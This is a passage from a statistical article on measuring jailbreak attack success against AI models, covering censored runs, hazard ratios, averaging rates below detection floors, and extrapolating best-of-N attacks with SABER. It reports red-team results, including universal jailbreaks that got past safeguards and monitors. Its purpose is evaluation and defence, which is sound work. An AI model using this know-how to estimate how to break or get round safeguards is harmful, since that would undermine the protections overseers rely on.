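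People who benchmark solvers (programs that search for answers to logic and planning problems) also have many runs that time out. They often use a penalised average, which counts each timed-out run as a multiple of the cap, usually two or ten. For the nine requests in the example above, counting each of the four failures as ten times the cap gives an average of 91 attempts, with the failures contributing 800 of the 819 total. With a factor of two, the average is 19.9. The factor reflects how bad the evaluator considers a failure to be, so the average depends on that judgement as well as on the attack.

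*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) builds a similar judgement into a score that rises with success. A success on the first step scores 1, later successes lose points in proportion to the square of the number of extra steps, and failures score 0. A low average can mean the attack rarely worked or worked slowly, so the reader needs the plain ASR to tell which.

### When runs stop for a reason

Kaplan–Meier assumes that a run that stops early had the same chance of later success as the runs that continued past that point. Statisticians call this non-informative censoring. A cap fixed in advance satisfies this assumption, and so does a connection that fails at random. Testers violate it when they abandon attacks that look hopeless, because the runs they continue are the more promising ones.

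The effect can be large. Suppose that, with the same ten requests, the testers gave up after attempt 4 on the four that would have held for all 20. Survival after the three early successes is 0.7, as before. Only two requests are still under attack at attempt 5, and they break at attempts 5 and 9. The estimator shares the weight of the abandoned requests between these two, which the testers thought worth pursuing, so the estimate falls to 0.35 and then to zero. The curve therefore shows every request breaking within nine attempts, although at least four of the ten would have survived 20.

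The bias can also run the other way. If a provider suspends an account just as an attack is getting close to success, the lost runs are the ones most likely to succeed, and the survival curve is too high. Technical faults aren't always neutral either. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had AI models try to break into a deliberately insecure server in 400 runs. Errors in the connection to Anthropic's Claude ended some runs before any command had failed, or even before one had executed. As the paper points out, this inflated the share of Claude's commands that worked, which was 86.8%. The early endings distort this success rate in the same way that they distort a survival curve.

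A cap on money or tokens can also create informative censoring if the evaluators measure time in attempts. Refusals tend to be short, so a request that the model keeps refusing may get more attempts within the cap than one that draws long answers. Measuring time in the same unit as the cap removes this problem, though the choice of unit also matters for comparing models.

Evaluators can't tell from the data whether the censoring was informative, because that depends on attempts nobody made. They can at least record why each run ended and calculate survival for the two extreme cases, in which all the runs that ended early would have broken before the cap or all would have held. In the original example, survival at attempt 20 is 0.4 if the interrupted request would have broken and 0.5 if it would have held. In the second version, where five runs ended early (the interrupted one and the four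 that the testers abandoned), the range is from 0 to 0.5. Most readers would prefer that range to a precise-looking curve that ends at zero. It is better still to continue a random sample of the abandoned runs to the cap. If testers continue one in four, each of those runs can count as four in the analysis.

### Ten plans in seven languages

Talokar and colleagues presented the most thorough use of survival analysis in this field so far at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They took 44 harmful behaviours from AgentHarm, a benchmark for AI agents with tools, and used four versions of each, for a total of 176 prompts. The versions differ in how detailed the instructions are and whether they name the tools to use. One AI model devised up to ten plans per prompt, and another carried out each plan in a conversation of up to ten turns. Since every run had the same cap, their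 Kaplan–Meier curves are the observed ASR@k, where k is the number of plans.

Much of the data is right-censored. The researchers report the ASR separately for prompts with and without tool names. When the two halves are averaged, all ten plans failed on about 71% of prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 56% for GPT-5.1, so the median number of plans needed to succeed against these two models is known only to exceed ten. For Qwen3-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, all ten plans failed on only about 15% of prompts.

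To summarise each curve in one number, they introduce Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, the sum of the discovery curve over the budget:

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

RMJD is 0 if no prompt breaks and 10 if every prompt breaks on the first plan. By this measure, Qwen3-Next was the easiest model to misuse, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the hardest. As intended, RMJD separates two models that reach the same final ASR at different speeds, but it can also give the same value to very different curves. An attack that breaks half the prompts with the first plan and none afterwards scores 5, as does one that breaks none with the first five plans and all of them with the sixth. Telling these attacks apart requires the curve or the final ASR, which is printed beside the RMJD.

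The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the prompts as independent even though each behaviour has four prompts. For example, GPT-5.1's ASR on prompts without tool names was 49.8% ± 10.2 points, and that margin is about what 88 independent prompts would give. Those 88 prompts are two versions each of 44 behaviours. If both versions of a behaviour always had the same outcome, the margin would be about ±15 points.

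Talokar and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent is easier to misuse in languages other than English. For this they used the Cox model, which David Cox introduced in 1972 to estimate how a factor raises or lowers the hazard without specifying the hazard's shape. In their version,

hazard for behaviour i at plan s = h_i(s) × exp(β)

where h_i(s) is the hazard in English and β is the effect of the other language. Each behaviour has its own baseline h_i(s), so the model compares languages only within the same behaviour, and a difference between easy and hard behaviours can't pass for a difference between languages. The quantity exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that each plan is twice as likely to break an agent that has held so far. The model assumes that this ratio is the same for the first plan as for the tenth.

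There were 18 comparisons with English, six languages on each of three models. The 95% interval excluded a ratio of 1 in five of them:

| Model | Language | 95% interval for the hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Next | Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | French | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 |

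If language made no difference, about one interval in 18 would still exclude 1 by chance. Two results remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons: Telugu on Qwen3-Next (hazard ratio near 0.57) and Urdu on Gemini 3 Flash (near 1.57). If a behaviour had a 40% chance of surviving ten plans in English, a hazard ratio of 1.57 would reduce that chance to roughly 24%.

The results don't support the common finding from chatbots that safety is weaker in languages with less training data, since the two such languages showed opposite effects. A low hazard ratio also doesn't necessarily mean better refusals. When the researchers read the Qwen3-Next conversations, the low ratios seemed to be mainly due to clumsy tool use in other languages. The agent complied, but its output didn't achieve the attacker's goal, so the judge recorded no success. The hazard model counts such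 failures as survival, just as it counts refusals.

### Identical prompts and a falling hazard

Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, applied the same methods to a simpler experiment. He took 60 harmful prompts, 20 from each of three categories, and sent them to three small models that run on a laptop. Each prompt went to each model word for word up to ten times, in a new conversation every time, until a judge ruled that the model had complied. Topol describes the work as preliminary. (He calls the censoring "informative" at one point, in the everyday sense that a surviving prompt tells us something, and later correctly lists non-informative censoring as an assumption. With a fixed cap of ten, the assumption holds.)

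| Model | ASR after 10 attempts | Reported median | Survival at attempt 5 | Survival at attempt 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.52 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.07 | 6 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The reported medians can't be medians of the survival curves. On Llama 3.2, 54 of the 60 prompts were still unbroken after ten attempts, so the median time to first success is above ten. The reported median of 2 can only be the median among the six prompts that broke. In one category, only one of 20 prompts broke on Llama 3.2, yet the table gives a median of 3 beside a survival of 0.95. Topol notes that a dash replaces any median where more than half the prompts were censored. Nine of the twelve rows in his full table meet that condition, but eight of those show a number instead.

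Phi-3 Mini does have a median, but it isn't 2 either. Survival was 0.57 at attempt 5 and had reached 0.48 by attempt 10, so the true median is from 6 to 10. The reported figures put Phi-3 Mini level with Llama 3.2, although the judge found more than five times as many successes on Phi-3 Mini. They also make Llama 3.2 look much weaker than Qwen 3. Topol's log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, found no significant difference between those two (p = 0.48). His main conclusion, that Phi-3 Mini was much the weakest of the three, is unaffected because it is based on the curves.

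Topol's second claim is that the hazard on Phi-3 Mini, which was highest over the first six attempts and then fell, suggests "a critical window where safety guardrails weaken". He proposes closer monitoring or clearing the conversation during that window. But every attempt with a given prompt used the same words and began in an empty conversation, so that prompt's chance of success was the same each time. The experiment therefore already included his proposed defence of clearing the conversation.

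The hazard for the whole set of prompts can fall even when each prompt's success rate stays constant, because the easy prompts break first and leave the hard ones behind. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 50% of the time on half the prompts and 2% of the time on the other half. The hazard at the first attempt is the average, 26%. By the fifth attempt, most of the easy prompts have been broken and the hazard is 5.0%. By the tenth it is 2.1%, close to the rate for hard prompts alone. Medical statisticians call this a frailty effect. The death rate in a group of patients can fall over time because the frailest die early, even if nobody's health improves.

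A mixture of constant success rates can produce only a level or falling hazard, so any rise under Topol's conditions would be noise. To test whether a model changes under repeated attack, evaluators would have to continue each attack after its first success, so that they could compare the success rates of early and late attempts at the same request. This matters most for attacks within one long conversation or by an attacker who learns from each refusal, where the hazard for a single request may well rise.

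Judge errors could also explain part of the pattern on the two stronger models. Topol checked the judge against 749 human-labelled cases, and it disagreed with the labels in 17% of them. He doesn't separate false alarms from missed successes. If the judge had a false-alarm rate of 1% per attempt, 9.6% of prompts would appear broken within ten attempts even if no attack had worked, and the hazard would be constant. Topol describes the hazards for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, which have ASRs of 10% and 7%, as largely constant. That doesn't show that the successes were false, but the two models have only ten broken prompts between them, so someone could read them all in an afternoon.

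Plotting first successes as a share of all attacks, instead of those still running, causes a related confusion. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that 247 of 477 successes by one iterative attack on Claude Fable 5 came at its first step, and concluded that further steps bring diminishing returns. But an attacker takes further steps only on requests that haven't broken yet, so the return on a further step is the hazard, the share of those requests that break at that step. Calculating it requires the number still unbroken. If the hazard were a constant 50%, half of all requests would break at the first step and a quarter at the second, but any request that reached the tenth step would still have a 50% chance of breaking there.

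### None found in N hours

Developers and government institutes increasingly publish how much effort went into a result. Anthropic reports prompt-injection figures after 1, 10 and 15 attempts, which give three points on a discovery curve. The effort of human testers and automated searches is harder to count in attempts, so reports tend to measure it in hours or dollars.

When testers find no jailbreak in N hours, the time to the first jailbreak is right-censored, and turning it into a bound requires an assumption about the hazard. If the search finds jailbreaks at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of finding none in N hours is e^(−λN). Setting this probability to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/N, which is the rule of three again, so the average time to find a jailbreak is at least about N/3 hours with 95% confidence. For example, finding none in 300 hours supports an average of at least about 100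 hours.

The constant rate describes human testers poorly, because they spend the first days learning how a system behaves and may then make progress quickly. For the same reason, ten testers working 30 hours each aren't equivalent to one tester working 300. They give ten observations censored at 30 hours, which can't be used to infer what a tester would find in hour 40 without assuming a constant rate.

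The best-known figures in hours are uncensored. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes two tests of safeguards against biological misuse on models released six months apart. Expert testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model and more than seven hours for the second. These are observed times to first success, since the Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

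The report describes the gap as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort. If each figure comes from a single search, that ratio is less certain than it looks, because times to first success vary greatly. If the two models were equally strong and the hazard were constant, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first about 2% of the time. Other evidence favours a real improvement, since the first jailbreak was already public and the second had to be invented. Still, several independent searches per model would give much stronger evidence than one.

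The hours also depend on what the testers are looking for. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, the speaker says it took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories, so an average over categories would not match either time.

Attack times are also harder to interpret when developers repair the system during testing. According to The Decoder, the UK Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and the Institute couldn't verify the final version. Six hours is an observed time only for the version the Institute attacked, so the final version has neither an observed time nor a lower bound.

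The same point applies to the largest number of hours in any of these reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. The searches did find universal jailbreaks, so this total is not a count of hours without a success. The best jailbreak achieved a 10.0% success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, and 0% when retested after OpenAI strengthened them. A lower bound on the hours needed to find a universal jailbreak for the released model would have to come from new searches, and would count only the hours after the last repair.

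The system card also covers several rounds of testing by the UK Institute. In every round so far, its testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, often within hours, and OpenAI then worked to block them. The testers had help that real attackers lack, including access to the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. The Institute expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks. Since every round ended in a success, the most useful figure would be the time each one took. Rising times would be evidence that the repairs were making the next jailbreak harder to find, but "often within hours" is too imprecise to show whether the times rose.

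FAR.AI's security leaderboard comes closest to reporting censored results as censored. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), prints a ">" before the cost wherever the search found no universal jailbreak. The $14,200 quoted earlier is a statistical lower bound calculated from the search, not the search's budget. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, 63 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

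The automated judge's errors weaken this lower bound. Human experts labelled 600 responses, and a second review showed that the judge missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those error rates applied throughout, an attack would have to really succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to put it above the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models. The evidence for the strongest models is thin. In a preliminary breakdown, human labellers found only five successes on GPT-5.5, and the judge missed all five.

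FAR.AI did not break GPT-5.6, but the UK Institute's testers broke it in every round. These results are compatible because FAR.AI used only fixed attacks and deliberately left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, while the UK Institute's testers used inside information to revise their attacks, on versions that OpenAI was still repairing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) accordingly describes the figure of more than $14,000 as "not a certificate of safety" and says it applies only to attackers who search with FAR.AI's own tools.

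## Averaging success rates when some lie below the floor

Readers usually want one figure per model, which means averaging the rows of its table, including the zeros. For the two invented models, the result depends heavily on which average is used. Each model was tested on ten attack types, with 100 attempts per type, and eight types never succeeded on model A.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | What it estimates |
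|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 10% | Success rate of an attacker who picks a type at random |
| Geometric mean | at most 5.2% | 9.1% | Typical rate when only ratios matter |
| Median | below 2.95% | 10.5% | Rate that half the types exceed |
| Maximum | 60% | 15% | Success rate of an attacker who knows the best type |
| Success-only mean | 50% | 10% | Average strength of the types seen to work |

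The success-only mean is the most misleading of the five. It makes model A look five times as vulnerable as model B and doesn't show that all ten types work on B. It can also move in the wrong direction. If the developer of model A blocked type 2, the figure would rise from 50% to 60%. If evaluators then found an extra type that succeeded once in 100 attempts, it would fall to about 31%.

The maximum doesn't depend on the zeros, and it suits a defender who expects attackers to share what works. But it tends to grow with the number of types tried, and it is partly luck. If ten types each had a true success rate of 10% and were tried 100 times each, the highest observed rate would average about 15%, the same as the maximum on model B.

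In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested one family of attacks on Mistral-7B in 36 configurations, using the same 100 requests each time. The best configuration succeeded on 81% of the requests, while the mean was 15.9% and the median 2%. Fifteen configurations succeeded on none. For every request, at least one configuration succeeded, so the best configuration's rate understated what an attacker who tried them all could do. The researchers want papers to publish the best rate, the mean and the share of requests on which any configuration succeeded. The *DecisionRobust* benchmark (2026) reports a similar pair of figures, counting the samples on which any attack variant succeeds and giving the share of all variants that succeed.

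Both the mean and the combined coverage have problems. Adding 36 configurations that never work would halve the mean to 8% without making the attacker any less capable. The combined coverage gives the judge 36 chances to mistake a failed attack for a success, so false positives accumulate as they do over repeated attempts.

On model A, the two middle types both scored zero, so we know only that the median lies below the floor. It would stay there even if type 1 succeeded on every attempt. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) focuses on means partly because medians hide such extremes.

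The geometric mean of ten rates is the tenth root of their product, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. Antibody researchers often use it. *Using interpretable machine learning to extend heterogeneous antibody-virus datasets* explains that the readings span orders of magnitude, so the largest would dominate an ordinary average. The same reasoning can apply to attacks, since a type with a 0.1% success rate takes ten times as many attempts per success, on average, as one with a 1% rate. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros* (2018) develops a modified formula. The formula doesn't solve the problem here, because a type with zero successes in 100 attempts may still have a true rate above zero.

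### How far the unseen rates can move the mean

To see how much the zeros matter, we can replace all eight on model A with the same small rate and recalculate:

| Rate assumed for each zero | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (about the floor) | 12.4% | 5.2% |
| 1.5% (about half the floor) | 11.2% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 10.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 0.35% |
| 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

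The arithmetic mean depends on the sum of the rates, and the eight small rates add little to 60% and 40%. The geometric mean depends on their product, so dividing eight of the ten rates by ten divides the mean by about six. For a single type, 100 failures in a row are likely whether the true rate is 0.5% or 0.1%. Two evaluators with identical data could therefore report geometric means of 1.3% and 0.35%, without any arithmetic error, if one used 0.5% for the eight low rates and the other used 0.1%.

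How much the unseen values matter therefore depends on the scale used for averaging, but the arithmetic mean is stable only while the floor is low. If the evaluators had tried each of the eight failed types only ten times, the floor would be 26%, and the arithmetic mean could be anywhere from 10% to 31%.

Putting all eight types at their floors is also more cautious than necessary. Eight types with success rates of 2.95% would almost never all fail 100 times in a row. If all 800 failed attempts were independent, the *average* rate of the eight types is below 0.37% with 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the types' rates differ, because for a given average rate, 800 straight failures are most likely when all the rates are equal. If the 60% and 40% are exact, the bound limits the arithmetic mean to 10.3% and the geometric mean to about 1.0%. The geometric mean could still be as low as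 zero. For the arithmetic mean, the ordinary sampling error in the two successful types (about ±1.4 points) is now larger than the uncertainty from all eight zeros (about 0.3 points).

### Bounds and substitutes

The simplest honest remedy is to calculate the average twice, once with every unseen value at zero and once with each at its limit, and to publish both. Food safety researchers do this routinely. *First Total Diet Study of Aflatoxins in Singapore* reports a lower and an upper estimate because 96% of the tests for these mould toxins found nothing above the detection limit. For model A, the arithmetic mean runs from 10% to 12.4% and the geometric mean from 0% to 5.2%. The second range is too wide for readers to rely on any one value inside it.

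Researchers who want a single figure often substitute a constant for each unseen value, usually the limit or half the limit. Using the full limit overstates the mean, because the unseen values are below the limit. Cameron explains in *Benefits of Monte Carlo Imputation of Non-detects in Environmental Data* that half the limit is the expected value if the unseen values are spread evenly between zero and the limit. That assumption is doubtful for attack types, because many of them may not work at all.

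Antweiler and Taylor (2008), in *Evaluation of Statistical Treatments of Left-Censored Environmental Data*, tested substitution on 44 data sets from water, sediment and tissue samples. One instrument had failed to detect some of the values, but a more sensitive instrument had measured the same samples, so they could calculate the true averages. Substituting zero or the full detection limit gave badly biased results. Substituting half the limit worked much better. In the 32 data sets with less than 70% of values censored, it gave a mean within 5% of the true one 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the Kaplan–Meier method adapted to left-censored data.

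No method gave good estimates when more than 70% of values were below the limit, and model A has 80% below it. *Characterization of the Chronic Risk and Hazard of Hazardous Air Pollutants* found that the bias became as large as the estimate when more than 85% of values were below the limit. Kaplan–Meier doesn't help with model A either, because, as *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* points out, its mean equals the mean from substituting the limit when there is only one limit. For model A, both means are 12.4%. *Applying the exposome concept in birth cohort research* recommends that researchers with more than about 80% of values below the limit either drop the variable or record only whether they detected anything.

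Helsel (2006) is stricter, arguing in *Fabricating data* that substitution is generally unacceptable in scientific research because it can hide real differences and create false ones. This is compatible with Antweiler and Taylor's results, since they tested summaries of one data set at a time, and the danger is greatest in comparisons. Suppose two attack types never work, and evaluators tried one of them 10 times and the other 1,000 times. Substituting half the floor gives a success rate of 13% for the first and 0.15% for the second. The first then looks more than 80 times as strong, although the two differ only in how often they were tried.

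According to *Administrative Censoring in Ecological Analyses of Autism and a Bayesian Solution*, substitution does little harm when few values are censored and the limit is small compared with most of the measurements. Model A meets neither condition, since eight of its ten values are censored. Substitution has little effect on its arithmetic mean only because two very large values dominate the sum.

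### The Tobit model

Instead of inventing a value for each zero, statisticians can fit a distribution to all the rows and use each censored row only for what it establishes. The Tobit model, named after the economist James Tobin, assumes that the values follow a normal distribution. For rates that span orders of magnitude, one would apply it to their logarithms. If y_i is the logarithm of a measured rate and c_i the logarithm of the limit in a censored row, the log-likelihood is

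Σ log[φ((y_i − μ)/σ)/σ] over the measured rows + Σ log Φ((c_i − μ)/σ) over the censored rows

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. A measured row contributes the probability density at its value, and a censored row contributes the probability of falling below its limit. A computer then finds the μ and σ that make the data most likely, and e^μ estimates the geometric mean. Each row keeps its own limit, so ten failures and 1,000 failures no longer stand for two different strengths. *A Method to screen U.S. environmental biomonitoring data* uses this likelihood for chemicals measured in people, with a separate limit for each person where necessary.

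The statistical model needs enough measured values to show the shape of the distribution, and model A has only two. Fitting it to model A's table with a limit of 2.95% gives a geometric mean of 0.11%, but the fitted spread is so wide that the implied arithmetic mean is about 600%, which is impossible for a success rate. Modelling the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), would keep every rate below 100%, but two measured values would still be too few to establish the distribution's shape.

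Laboratory data show the same weakness in milder form. In Antweiler and Taylor's tests, maximum likelihood, the method behind the Tobit model, did far worse than every other method except substituting zero or the full limit. *Attempt of Bayesian Estimation from Left-censored Data* compared several methods on measurements of chromium in mineral water, more than half of which were below the limit. Kaplan–Meier, regression, maximum likelihood and substituting half the limit gave means within about 14% of each other. But the standard deviation from maximum likelihood was 2.5 times the one from Kaplan–Meier, and the one from a Bayesian fit was about three times as large.

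The Tobit model also treats the limit as certain, but the 2.95% floor is only a confidence bound. The model is therefore best used only for tables that show "below 1%" without the counts.

### Partial pooling

With the counts available, a hierarchical binomial model can use them directly. It treats the number of successes for type j as a binomial result with its own success rate, p_j, and treats the ten rates as draws from a common distribution. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this as a middle way between complete pooling, which assumes a single rate for everything, and no pooling, which estimates each rate separately. With a beta distribution for the common part, the estimate for each type is

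w × (its own observed rate) + (1 − w) × (the group average), with w = n/(n + M)

Here n is the number of attempts with that type, and M is larger when the types are more alike. Noisy estimates from few attempts move furthest towards the group, because w is small when n is small.

The rates on model B differ only a little more than chance would produce if all ten types were equally strong. Fitting a beta distribution to their mean and their spread beyond chance gives an M of about 151, so w is 0.4. The estimate for type 1 falls from 15% to 12%, and the estimate for type 10 rises from 3% to 7.2%. On model A the rates are so far apart that M is about 0.95 and w is 0.99. The estimate for type 1 falls only from 60% to 59.5%, and each zero becomes 0.09%.

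That 0.09% depends on how the beta distribution is fitted. Maximum likelihood gives 0.04% instead. The arithmetic mean is 10.0% with either method, but the geometric mean of the ten estimates falls from 0.33% to 0.16%. Partial pooling replaces the zeros with reasonable values, but it can't add information about small rates that isn't in the data.

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for such models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) used it to estimate Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall performance from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Claude scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two scores. A simple average of the two scores would as well, but Luettgau and colleagues argue that it wouldn't give a reliable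 measure of uncertainty.

Evaluators who copy this example need to change the prior, the distribution of what they consider plausible before seeing the data. The example's prior for the average was centred on a 50% success rate, with most of its weight between roughly 10% and 90%. This is sensible for a knowledge test, but it would pull the estimates for failed attacks upwards. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what results a prior implies before fitting the model.

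Partial pooling also assumes that evaluators have no reason to expect one attack type to be stronger than another. Suppose they add a new type on model B and it succeeds in three of five attempts. With M still at 151, its estimated rate is 11.6%, because pooling pulls the estimate most of the way to the shared mean. A security team would want to test that attack further, so reports should show the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

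These models are still uncommon in AI evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that they gave the most stable estimates on a benchmark for AI agents. Their estimates of the effect of extra reasoning were a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), a jailbreak study, fits a related Bayesian model to individual successes and failures, with attack strategy as one of the factors.

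### How much each attack type should count

So far every type has counted equally. *RoboJailBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots controlled by AI, averages over attack techniques this way. *CIBER* (2026), which tests agents that run code, divides total successes by total attempts, so methods with more test samples count more. The two approaches agree when every type has the same number of attempts. If the evaluators of model A had made 1,000 attempts of type 1 and 100 of each of the others, and the rates had stayed the same, the pooled figure would be 34% instead of 10%.

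*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with eleven attacks, collecting about the same number of responses from each attack. The pooled rate of unsafe responses was 18.65%, compared with 11.08% for the same requests without an attack. Average rates for categories of attack ranged from 12.0% to 35.7%, so a different mix of attacks could have changed the pooled rate considerably. The benchmark also used the configuration of each attack that had been most successful on a few development models, which makes the result closer to an average of maxima than to an average over everything an attacker might try.

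The absolute level of these figures is also doubtful, because the benchmark's automated judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe responses in a set labelled by people. If that error rate had applied throughout the benchmark, the overall rate could not have been as low as 18.65%. The labelled responses must therefore have been harder to judge than the rest, and the judge's true error rate on the benchmark is unknown.

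Equal weights require no data on real attackers, anyone can reproduce the calculation, and extra testing of one type doesn't change its weight. Their main weakness is that the result depends on how evaluators divide attacks into types. If types 3 to 10 on model A were eight variants of one method, counting them as one type would raise the mean from 10% to 33%. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) deals with a similar problem by grouping test prompts with similar meanings and weighting each group equally. Evaluators could group attack types too, but they would have to decide how similar two methods must be to count as one.

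The alternative is to weight each attack type by how often attackers use it. Engineers call a description of how people will use a system its operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates overall reliability as Σ W_i p_i, where p_i is the reliability in one area of use and W_i is that area's share of use. The same formula works with attack types and their success rates. If the weights are uncertain, a probability distribution replaces each fixed number.

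Such weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of all attacks use type 1 and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining nine types. The average is then 32% for model A and 12% for model B. If type 10 makes up half of the attacks instead, the averages are 5.6% and 6.9%, and model B looks weaker. The rates below the floor matter more in the second case, because 89% of the weight falls on types that never succeeded on model A. Setting the rates for those types to the floor would raise model A's average from 5.6% to 8.2%.

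Weighting each attack type by how often attackers use it is appropriate for estimating how much harm a model will do under present conditions, but evaluators rarely have data on use. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. Attackers also change their habits once they learn what works. If they all moved to the strongest type, the weighted average would equal the highest success rate of any type. If a developer publishes the successes and attempts for each type, readers can apply weights that fit the attackers they expect.

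## Estimating success beyond the budget

An evaluator may be able to make only 100 attempts per request, while an attacker with a script can make 10,000. The discovery curve ends at the evaluator's budget cap, so estimating the ASR at the attacker's budget requires extending the curve. The extension depends on the requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded.

Up to the cap, evaluators can calculate the ASR directly. If they made M attempts at a request and k succeeded, the chance that N attempts picked at random from those M include a success is

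1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Zhang and colleagues average this over requests to get the ASR@N for any N up to M. A request with three successes in 100 attempts, for example, has a 27% chance of breaking within ten. The formula stops at M, because nobody can pick 1,000 attempts out of 100.

### Why the hardest requests matter most

If request i has a per-attempt success rate p_i, then

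ASR@N = 1 − the average of (1 − p_i)^N over all requests

The average success rate per attempt isn't enough to calculate the ASR at a larger budget. If every request in a test set has a 1% success rate per attempt, the ASR@100 is 63% and the ASR@1000 is almost 100%. In another test set, one request in ten has a 10% success rate per attempt, and the attack never succeeds on the rest. The average is again 1%, but the ASR is 10% after 100 attempts and doesn't rise with more.

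Zhang and colleagues found a difference of this kind between two defences for the Gemma-2-9B model, testing each with 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. One defence stopped 99.8% of attempts, but the 20 or so that succeeded were spread over 12 requests. The other stopped 95.6%, and the 440 or so that succeeded were concentrated on 10 requests.

As N grows, the result depends increasingly on the requests with the lowest success rates. At a 1% success rate, at least one of 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed, but all 1,000 would fail 37% of the time at a 0.1% rate and 90% of the time at a 0.01% rate. An evaluation with 100 attempts is barely enough to distinguish the last two rates, since it would show no successes 90% and 99% of the time, respectively.

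If each request is attempted 100 times, putting its observed success rate, k/n, into the formula for ASR@N gives an ASR@1000 practically the same as the observed ASR@100. This is because the formula treats a request with no successes as one that can never break, and one with even a single success as almost certain to break within 1,000 attempts.

### The SABER estimate

Feng and colleagues call their alternative SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". It assumes that success rates vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, whose density at rate p is proportional to

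p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

Here α is a shape parameter, not the true success rate it stood for earlier. For small p, the share of requests with a rate below p is proportional to p^α, so α determines how many very hard requests there are. The number of requests with rates below 0.01% is a tenth of the number below 0.1% if α is 1, but about half if α is 0.3.

The evaluators make n attempts at each request and record the number of successes, k. Averaging the binomial probability of k over the Beta distribution gives the Beta-binomial probability

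P(k) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A computer finds the α and β that make the results for all requests together most likely. An unbroken request enters as a request that survived n attempts, which is evidence of a low rate but not of a zero rate. The number of attempts can also differ between requests.

The fitted distribution then gives the share of requests that survive N attempts:

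1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so the share of unbroken requests follows a power law: every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies it by 10^(−α). Feng and colleagues mostly use an "anchored" version, which starts from the observed ASR@n and takes only α from the fit:

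estimated ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose the ASR@100 is 40%. If α is 0.3, the unbroken share falls from 60% to 30% by attempt 1,000, for an ASR of 70%. If α is 0.1, it falls only to 48%, for an ASR of 52%. The difference is much larger for the number of attempts needed to break 90% of requests, which is about 39,000 if α is 0.3 and about six billion if α is 0.1. (One statement in the paper, that risk grows rapidly when α is small, is the reverse of what its formula implies.) The published confidence interval for the anchored estimate allows for error in α but treats the ASR@n as exact.

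Before SABER, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) reported that −log(ASR@N) falls roughly as a power of N, and fitted a curve to it without modelling the individual requests. SABER explains why such a curve might appear. The two laws agree when the ASR is near 100%, because −log(ASR) is then close to 1 − ASR, but they differ at lower rates. For example, with an ASR@100 of 40% and an exponent of 0.3, the older law predicts an ASR@1000 of 63%, while SABER's predicts 70%.

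### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

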